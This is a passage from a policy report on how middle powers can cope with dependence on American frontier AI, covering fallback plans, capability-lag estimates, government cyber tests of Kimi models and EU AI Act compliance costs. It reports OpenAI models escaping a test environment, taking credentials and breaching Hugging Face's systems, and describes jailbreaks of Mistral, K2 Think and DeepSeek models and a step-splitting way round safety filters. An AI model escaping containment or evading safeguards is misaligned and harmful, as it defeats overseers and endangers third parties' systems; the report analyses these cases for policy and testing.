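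Upstage would receive some of that money and was preparing to go public, so it had reasons to stress the danger. It also had a usable model. A preview of Solar Open 2 scored 44.4 on an index of general AI ability, which the company said was level with OpenAI's GPT-5. A Korean firm that lost access to Fable could have switched to Solar and kept working with a model roughly as good as the best American ones of the previous summer.

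Even with Solar, South Korea depends on American decisions, because Upstage trains on Nvidia chips, whose export the Commerce Department also controls. Kim's argument is a reason to fund Upstage, not to exempt it from safety tests.

President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that some countries may turn to Chinese AI instead, which would leave them dependent on a different supplier.

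### A layered fallback

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey accept that nearly all countries will depend on foreign frontier models, and ask how those countries could withstand an interruption in access. They recommend that a government negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on its own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve, share computing centres with its neighbours, train specialists and improve basic cyber security. They give rough costs for the measures that a state with no frontier developer could afford.

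| What the state pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

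A hospital system or power company would have at least two suppliers, preferably one from each of the two producing countries, and an open-weight model in reserve. It would regularly practise switching to the reserve. If the US government withdrew a model, the service would continue at a lower quality.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the reserve model's weights at home, because an outside hosting service can also cut off its customers. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A stored model is of little use without the hardware to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for its Kimi K3. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for an H100, 64 of them would cost about $1.1 million a year, and a government would probably need many such sets and more expensive chips.

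Access guarantees are harder to get. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to ask for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions and remedies. But they also describe how Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others GPS in a crisis, and decades of alliance had not made its assurances fully credible. They conclude that even Britain, which is spending billions of pounds on public computing, can't by itself buy continued access to American models.

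Under this plan, smaller national developers would mainly supply the reserve models. That could be a decent business for Mistral or Upstage, though governments might prefer to adapt an existing open-weight model for a few million dollars. The plan also strengthens the case for testing, because if hospitals and power companies will depend on a national model in an emergency, the government needs to know beforehand how the model behaves and how easily an attacker can misuse it.

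Woodward and Rogoyski warn against neglecting ordinary security work for any of this. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. They think a country with a small budget would almost certainly get more protection today by fixing these weaknesses than by training a model.

### What an allied frontier laboratory would cost

The layered strategy would keep services running but leave a country behind the frontier. Some researchers want middle powers to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June directive, Leicht (2026) estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite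 Britain, Japan and South Korea to join.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and secure data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Computing power to use until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |
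| Subsidies and other payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

These figures are educated guesses. For example, Leicht allows about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5–8 million a year he assumes for each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Chips and data centres make up more than half the total, so even large errors in the other rows would not change the total much.

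The project would cost about $125 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five large American technology companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, though those companies also serve billions of customers. Japan's plan to spend $6.3 billion on a national developer over five years is about an eightieth of Leicht's total. Leicht said in an interview with Tom Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

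Besides money, the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht suggests that the coalition could threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers need if Washington blocked the chips. He would also have the project buy companies such as Mistral and Cohere for their staff and data without keeping their structure, since he thinks they have failed to get close to the frontier. The plan would therefore end the independence of companies that many governments now support as national champions.

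Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if the United States keeps its best models to itself, a second-best model doesn't make up for lacking them, and if it sells them freely, other countries can buy them. His argument omits what happened in 2026, when the United States sold its models most of the time but interrupted the supply for a few weeks. A somewhat weaker domestic model is useful in those weeks. Leicht concedes that fast-followers offer secure access for uses that don't need frontier models, and he favours them if ordinary economic policy can produce them.

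He doesn't expect any treasury to pay for the full project. He would prefer middle powers to secure reliable access to American companies' models by offering what those companies need, such as data centres and advanced manufacturing. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

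The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that middle powers should try bargaining as a coalition before they spend $500 billion. The Netherlands has the chipmaking machines, South Korea makes advanced memory, and Japan makes other chip equipment. Such assets have brought little influence by themselves, because Washington can retaliate in trade, finance or defence. A coalition might do better. It could break up if the United States offered one member a separate deal, but Leicht's laboratory has the same weakness and costs far more to try.

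Even a successful bargain would be hard to enforce once the American lead grew. Forethought, which also advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI, suggests giving allies the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Few governments would sign such a deal, but the proposal shows that ordinary promises may do little to secure access.

### Harms that begin before anyone uses the model

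Supporters of rules for developers reply that rules on use come too late for abilities that a model gained in training. A law on use can punish someone who makes a nerve agent with a model's help, but only if the police find them, and a fine is unlikely to deter a terrorist. Resilience helps more against cyberattacks, which a hospital can prepare for by updating its software, than against a new pathogen.

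Some accidents happen before any customer is involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment by people rather than rogue machines, and want every organisation that runs AI agents to learn to contain them. But a rule for banks or hospitals would not have covered OpenAI's test. A middle power can't supervise OpenAI's laboratory anyway, as Leicht could answer, but it can supervise tests at Mistral or LG.

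The June episode also supports rules for developers. By changing one filter, Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique for Fable users everywhere, which no national rule on use could have done. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so a middle power contributed to the safety of a foreign model without a law requiring it. But the September order showed that this kind of influence depends on Washington's permission.

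A government has more freedom to regulate its own AI companies than foreign ones. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close some gaps in their own law without waiting for an international agreement, such as the lack of a legal link between a public testing body's findings and what happens next. If South Korea made Anthropic delay a release after a bad test result, it might provoke the White House, but applying the same rule to LG would mostly be a domestic matter.

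## Are models behind the frontier dangerous enough to need frontier safeguards?

A safety rule for LG or Mistral is worth its cost only if their models could do serious harm. Nobody appears to have published a thorough test of what malicious users could do with either company's models. The closest evidence comes from British and American government tests of the hacking ability of Chinese open-weight models, which also trail the best American ones.

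### The tests of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which describes two main tests.

The first was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. It tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. A model earns credit in stages, for example by crashing V8, then reading and changing its memory, and finally running any code an attacker chooses, which would let the attacker take over the target.

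The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model started with access to the network and had to work through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got ten attempts.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 on average |
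| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. Kimi K3 was therefore clearly better than the models people could already download, but still far behind the leading models.

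Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65 per cent for ten attempts and 90 per cent for 22. Retrying would be harder against a real company than on the simulated network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Because ten attempts is a small sample, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

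Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is also less certain than the other models' ratings because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker model that complies may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that blocks the request, so the gap for a criminal is probably smaller than in the table.

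### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, Kimi completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is effectively a tie. Kimi also completed a harder version once, and neither model completed the hardest network.

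*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anyone can now download about as much hacking ability, at least on these networks, as the US government tried to keep from foreigners with its June export controls.

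### What outsiders have tested in national models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of hacking ability for a general-purpose model from France, Canada, South Korea, Japan, India or the United Arab Emirates. Outsiders have tested some of these models, but mostly to see how easily their safeguards fail.

Mistral has had the most attention. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it had a reason to publicise them. Later that year, Cisco tried to get past the refusals of eight open-weight models over long conversations. It succeeded about 93 per cent of the time with Mistral Large 2, the highest rate of the eight. Government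 safety institutes from several countries tested a Mistral model in ten languages and found its safeguards worked better in some than in others.

K2 Think, which the Emirati company G42 developed with a university in Abu Dhabi, was released in September 2025. Within hours, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI got round its safeguards. The model displayed its reasoning, including the rules behind each refusal, so the researcher could reword his request until no rule blocked it.

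South Korea has begun official testing. In December 2025 its science ministry announced that the AI Safety Institute and a standards body had tested a model from the internet company Kakao, partly with questions about weapons and security. They rated it safer than comparable models from Meta and Mistral, but it was far smaller than the models in the national competition.

There seems to be no public outside test of dangerous abilities for models from Cohere in Canada, Sakana AI in Japan or Sarvam AI in India. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Sakana claims that its Fugu Ultra system can match Mythos by using American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. The American safeguards would presumably still apply to each request. But if Fugu Ultra splits an attack into harmless-looking steps and sends them to different models, a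 filter that checks each step separately could miss it. An outside test could show whether such an attack gets through.

Tests of safeguards can't show how dangerous a model is, because a chatbot that answers every question about nerve agents is harmless if its answers are useless. To judge how dangerous the national models are, we have to estimate their abilities from how far they trail frontier models.

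### How many months behind?

Researchers measure a model's lag by finding the first leading model that scored at least as well and counting the time since it came out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of ability, and Epoch AI has made similar estimates with its own index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the lag in hacking.

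| Models | Ability | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
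| GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The national developers are probably further behind. Upstage previewed Solar Open 2, which it rated level with GPT-5, ten months after OpenAI released GPT-5. One estimate based on converting benchmark scores into dates put Mistral less than five months behind in July 2024, but almost eighteen months behind in February 2026. These figures depend a lot on the date of measurement, because a developer's lag grows every month until it releases a better model. Ten to eighteen months is a reasonable guess for the stronger national developers.

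How far a model lags the frontier overall is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is in a specific area. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model released six months before it, but matched one released only four months before it in hacking. A national developer that concentrates on coding could likewise produce a model that is closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

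Still, the estimates allow a guess about today's models. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after GPT-5. A Korean model level with GPT-5 would therefore probably stop before step 11 of 32. Mistral's chief executive has said its models can match Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. If so, Mistral is much less far behind in hacking than its general scores suggest.

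The lag also indicates roughly when the danger will arrive. If Mythos 5 marks the frontier of June 2026, a developer ten months behind will match it in April 2027, and one eighteen months behind in December 2027. These dates assume that the lag stays the same, but AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

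### From $100 million to $5 million

Falling costs are one reason that followers catch up. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to reach today, and a small developer has $5 million to spend. The cost has to fall 20-fold before the developer can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is:

t = ln 20 / ln r

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. That gives 3.00 / 2.56 = 1.17 years, or 14 months.

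However, they measured the price of running a finished model, which matters more to customers and attackers than to a company that has to train one. If the $42 attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro became cheaper at this rate, a year later it would cost about $3. Prices also fall at different rates for different abilities. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.23-fold fall on another.

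For a developer, a better calculation combines two other trends. Each year, companies need less computing to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the amount falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. A dollar also buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Multiplying 10 by 1.49 shows that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 15-fold a year.

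| Cost | Yearly fall | Time from $100 million to $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, average | 13-fold | 14 months |
| Running a model, when an ability is new | 75-fold | 8 months |
| Running a model, two years later | 4.7-fold | 23 months |
| Training a model, best guess | 15-fold | 13 months |
| Training a model, slow end of the range | 3-fold | 33 months |
| Training a model, fast end of the range | 75-fold | 8 months |

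The best single estimate of the wait is therefore a little over a year, but it could be well under a year or nearly three years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* supports the low end of that range. The more cautious estimate used earlier for compute thresholds, in which the computing needed falls by two-thirds a year, gives a wait of two years.

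A small developer may not get the average improvement. Some new training methods save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones, which favours the leaders. But followers can benefit from distillation, in which a company trains a small model on a stronger model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability using 3 per cent of the training compute. The calculation also leaves out salaries and failed experiments, so a company with a total budget of $5 million would have to wait longer.

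### Time to copy, or a line to cross

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how an AI capability spreads as training becomes more efficient. The biggest spender develops it first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually an individual. By then, the biggest spender has a more capable model. People can draw opposite conclusions about safety from this sequence.

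Supporters of light duties can point to the delay. By the time Upstage can build a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the leading laboratories should know which safeguards work, so Upstage can copy them. Defenders will also have had months to use the stronger models to find and fix flaws. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

The benefit of the delay depends on how people use it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months after Mythos 5, and the model still refused none of the institute's tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Even with more time, an open-weight developer can't copy safeguards such as monitoring conversations or banning users, but Cohere or Mistral could use them on models they run only on their own servers.

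People also disagree about how quickly defenders can use the time. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

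Supporters of a single standard can reply that a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, however far it trails the frontier. An unpatched hospital server is no safer because a better model exists. Kimi K3 was far behind the American models in July and still completed an attack on a poorly defended network. In hacking, though, the dangerous level rises as organisations repair their systems, so a model that would have been dangerous in 2026 may be much less so in 2028. For pathogens it hardly changes, because nobody can fix the weaknesses of the human immune system in a few months.

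A new model can cause accidents even if people can already download a similar one, so the objection that it adds little danger applies only to deliberate misuse. If a Mistral agent as skilled as Kimi K3.1 Pro went wrong inside a bank's network, Kimi's availability would not reduce the damage. Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

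On balance, the evidence favours the fixed line for open-weight models and suggests the delay has some value for models that a company runs itself. Most national models are probably still below the line for hacking, so it would be hard to justify requiring the full set of frontier safeguards for all of them now. An exemption of several years would also be hard to justify, because the stronger developers could match Mythos 5 in 2027.

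### Results that would settle it

Testers could start by running the newest models from Mistral, Cohere, LG and others through the same simulated networks as Kimi, with safeguards switched off. Ten attempts would be too few to clear a model, because one that failed all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, testers would need to see 59 failures in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. AISI paid about $85 in computing for a full run with Claude Opus, and 59 runs at that price would cost about $5,000.

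Hacking tests don't show how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but a separate experiment could. Researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills, with one group using the national model, another using Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a third using only a search engine. If the national model's group did no better than the search engine group, the model would not need special safeguards against that danger. If it did better than both other groups, releasing the model would add to the danger already posed by models that people can download.

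Testers would also need to attack the safeguards for a fixed number of hours and, for an open-weight model, try to remove them by retraining. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a useful template because it covers general ability, hacking and safeguards.

| Result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The model fails the network attacks and gives novices no extra help | Light duties until the next major model |
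| It succeeds, but safeguards on the company's own servers hold | Release it as a hosted service with those safeguards |
| It succeeds, and the safeguards fail or users can remove them | Stronger safeguards before any release, and no open weights unless defenders are ready or the model adds little to what people can already download |

A government would need to repeat the tests on every major model, because a successor released months later can be much better at hacking, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

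## What does compliance cost a small developer?

Safety tests that a large laboratory can easily afford to repeat on every major model could take a noticeable share of a small developer's budget. How large a share is unclear, because no smaller national developer appears to have published what it spends on compliance. The available figures come from researchers, governments and campaigners. Most are estimates of the cost of meeting the EU's rules for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants, but people often quote them as if they applied to general-purpose models.

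### What the company has to pay for

| Cost | What the money buys | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | Staff and computing time to test for dangerous abilities | More capable models, more releases |
| Outside evaluations | Evaluators' fees, and staff to help them | More capable models, more releases |
| Documentation | Technical files and risk reports | More releases, more markets |
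| Security for the weights | Access controls, monitoring, trial break-ins | More capable attackers |
| Safeguards | Training the model to refuse, filtering requests | More users |
| Incident reporting | People who watch for incidents and can report them within days | More users, more markets |
| Legal work | Lawyers who work out which rules apply | More markets |
| Delay | Nothing: the company loses sales while a finished model waits | Slower testing |

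Some of these costs recur with every model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU's Code of Practice a developer must go through the risk-management process whenever it makes a major deployment decision, such as releasing a significant update. A company that releases three major versions in a year could pay for three rounds of evaluations.

The Code's drafters did not estimate the total cost. Their only remark on cost, quoted in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, is that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources".

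### An estimate from 2023

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of duties on general-purpose models. The non-profit published it while EU negotiators were still arguing about whether to regulate these models at all. It wanted strict rules, and it sought to show that developers could afford them by pricing the strictest draft under discussion, the European Parliament's Article 28b. Its researchers interviewed experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and based some estimates on fees in industries such as cars and medical devices.

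One estimate of the cost of internal evaluations assumes that a company training a model with 10^24 operations would need five extra people for three months: three legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year each, and two professional red-teamers on about €425,000 each. Their pay for the three months comes to €362,500. The estimate also assumes that the work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute.

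An outside evaluation of the same model takes a month and costs the company about €92,000. That covers ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, and one and a half of the company's own staff to help the evaluators. The researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that the model would fail and need a second round, which raises the expected cost by 10 per cent. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, they assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90 per cent chance of failure.

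The last part of the cost is documentation and a quality management system, the written procedures a company follows to ensure it complies with the rules. The Future Society estimated this at €360,000 for a model of any size.

| Training compute | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
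| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.3% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible, but smaller developers pay a larger share of their investment. From the top row of the table to the bottom, investment rises 33-fold while the compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold. At that rate, a company that doubles its investment adds about 11 per cent to its compliance cost.

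At the 2023 exchange rate, the two kinds of evaluation in the table together cost about $0.5 million for the smallest model and $1.1 million for the largest. Both totals are lower than the $2 million test in the earlier examples, but that price also covered repairs.

### The same bill for a €5 million project

Even the top row describes a rich company. The Future Society assumed that a developer, whatever the size of its model, buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff, half of what OpenAI spent in 2022. Staff costs therefore make up two-thirds of the €61 million. A small team that rented H100 chips at $2 an hour, the price used earlier, would pay about $1.4 million for 10^24 operations. If its whole project cost €5 million, the same €0.82 million compliance bill would be 16 per cent of that.

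That share is probably too high for a European company, for two reasons. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries, which it says are usually two to three times higher than European ones. And the final AI Act requires a quality management system only from providers of high-risk products, though the safety framework in the Code of Practice involves some similar work. If we halve the salaries and keep only €30,000 for documentation, the cost falls to about €290,000, or 6 per cent of the project.

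The quality management figure is also the weakest part of the estimate. The Future Society took €330,000 of it from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission paid for. Its figure came from one expert in health software at Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching a single medical device. Six of the eleven people who responded at a workshop thought his numbers the most realistic available, but 40 per cent of the estimated cost for the smallest model still rests on one person's account of medical software. The €330,000 is also the top of his range and already includes some documentation, so The Future Society probably counted that documentation twice.

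His numbers do give some independent support to the idea that compliance is regressive. Renda and colleagues split them into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of employees:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × employees / 100

A company of 100 people pays between €264,000 and €401,000 in its first year, and one of ten people pays between €177,000 and €252,000. The smaller company pays more than six times as much per employee, though the exact ratio depends on the assumption that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the study for calculating only total costs for the EU, which could not show whether small firms suffer more. This criticism is a little unfair given the study's formula, but people usually quote the totals.

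### When the bill arises under today's law

EU law would not require most of this from a company with a €5 million project. Its model would fall well short of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which takes about $14 million in rented chips to reach. Only the lighter duties on documentation, copyright and training data would apply. The think tank interface notes that the Code supplies a standard form for the documentation.

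So a small developer would pay roughly 6 to 16 per cent if its government adopted a single standard for every capable model, or if the Commission designated its model as a systemic risk. Many small developers can also stay below the compute threshold by training on a stronger model's answers. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the stronger model.

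Compliance is hardest for a developer just above the threshold. In The Future Society's table, it costs such a developer 0.4 per cent of its investment, but the €0.98 million cost is about 8 per cent of $14 million in chip rental. The developer may also have older models to bring into compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to do this for models released before August 2025. Those would include Mistral Large 2, if Epoch AI is right that its training used twice the threshold amount of compute.

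The Future Society counted no commercial model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2023. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that the largest training runs were approaching 10^27 by January 2026. If evaluation costs have grown as slowly as The Future Society assumed, they now take up an even smaller share of the leading developers' spending.

### Costs that the estimate leaves out

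The Future Society did not estimate the cost of securing the weights, reporting incidents, or delay. It also left out most of the cost of safeguards, reasoning that companies already train their models to avoid harmful speech. That is reasonable for insults and slurs, which customers dislike. But few customers would pay extra for a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, so a company might well not build one unless a rule required it.

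A filter also costs money every time someone uses the model. If a company spends €4 million a year on computing to answer requests and the filter adds 5 per cent, the filter costs €200,000 a year, about the price of two outside evaluations.

Renda and colleagues put the minimum cost of security at €30,000 to set up an ordinary information security system and €32,550 to audit it. Such a system would protect against careless staff and common criminals, but a company that had to resist a foreign intelligence service would need to spend far more. An open-weight developer avoids nearly all of this spending, because it has already published the model weights that a thief would want to steal.

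Incident reporting needs people who are available at short notice. Signatories of the EU Code also have five days to report a cybersecurity breach. Renda and colleagues allow €62,400 a year for one person to look after compliance, but someone else would have to cover when that person is on holiday.

Delay could easily cost more than everything else. Renda and colleagues call it "a major opportunity cost" but do not estimate it. One way to estimate it is to use the fall in AI prices, which Roodman and Bye measured at 13-fold a year, or 19 per cent a month. Suppose a new model would earn €500,000 in its first month, and its revenue then falls at that rate as rivals offer the same ability more cheaply.

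| Delay | Revenue lost | Share of what the model would ever earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €0.5 million | 19% |
| 2 months | €0.9 million | 35% |
| 3 months | €1.2 million | 47% |

A three-month wait would cost this company one and a half times The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost. The example is pessimistic, since a company can attract more users as prices fall and can run many tests on early versions while training continues. But it suggests that a regulator could help a small developer more by answering quickly than by shortening a form.

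### Where the 17 per cent figure comes from

People debating the AI Act often say it adds 17 per cent to the cost of AI. The number comes from Renda and colleagues, who estimated the cost of five requirements the Commission was planning for high-risk systems: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

They estimated that a company would spend 343 hours a year on these requirements for one product. At €32 an hour that is €10,977. They added €500 for data, €5,000 for security tests and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, and compared the total with a typical AI product worth €170,000:

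€29,277 / €170,000 = 17.2%

The figure is therefore the yearly compliance cost for one modest high-risk product, at a company that previously did none of this work. It does not cover training a general-purpose model. For the €61 million model in The Future Society's table, 17 per cent would be more than €10 million, about twelve times the estimated compliance cost for that model.

The best-known misuse came a few months later, when Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presented a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law. Multiplying the study's higher forecast of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, about €182 billion, by 17.2 per cent gives about €31 billion.

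CEPS, the think tank that had led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only about 10 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk, and that most companies already do part of the work, such as checking that their systems are accurate. With both corrections made and the cost of formal certification added, the figures in the study's tables come to about €4.4 billion over the same five years.

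CEPS also made a weaker complaint, about Mueller's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk product. It said he had probably just added the one-off cost of €330,000 to the yearly cost of €71,400, but Renda and colleagues do the same sum and give €401,450 as the top of their range for the first year. CEPS's better objection was that a company pays the full amount only if it doesn't already have a quality management system.

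Mueller defended his work in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), saying that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". That is true, which is why a figure for all AI spending was misleading.

Later papers have repeated the 17 per cent figure but changed its meaning. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes it as an addition to the development costs of "affected AI efforts". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes it as up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total expense, and says other countries' rules would add to this. A reader could easily apply either version to Mistral's models.

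The 17 per cent figure may be too low for the products it does describe. Most experts at the study's workshop said that AI specialists earn more than €32 an hour. Doubling that rate for the 343 hours alone would raise the figure to almost 24 per cent.

### Later figures and who produced them

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they also concern high-risk products. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates the cost of following the EU's technical standards and argues for fewer standards and later deadlines. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article opposing the law in its current form, gives figures for a company of 50 people. The lowest is about the same as the highest that Renda and colleagues give for a company of that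 size.

| Source | What it prices | Cost | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | Five requirements for one high-risk product | €29,277 a year | Researchers paid by the European Commission |
| Renda and colleagues | New quality system and one product, 100 employees | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year | The same |
| German Federal Statistical Office | One high-risk system | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | A government agency |
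| *Making digital regulation work* | Following technical standards, small company | From about €200,000 a year | Critics of the timetable |
| The Parliament Magazine | One high-risk product, 50 employees | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year | Critics of the law |
| The Future Society | One general-purpose model | €0.82–1.41 million | Campaigners for stricter rules |

Supporters of the rules produced the low estimate of compliance costs, while opponents produced some of the highest. A company that builds a general-purpose model and also sells a hiring tool based on it could face compliance costs for both.

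There is little evidence from actual bills. Academics and non-profits did most outside evaluations in 2023, so The Future Society had no market price to use and assumed $3,000 a day. AISI's computing bill for a full run of its network attack was about $85, which suggests that computing is cheap compared with specialists' time. The survey in which 98 per cent of Korean AI start-ups said they were unprepared measured their readiness, not their costs.

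### One model, several markets

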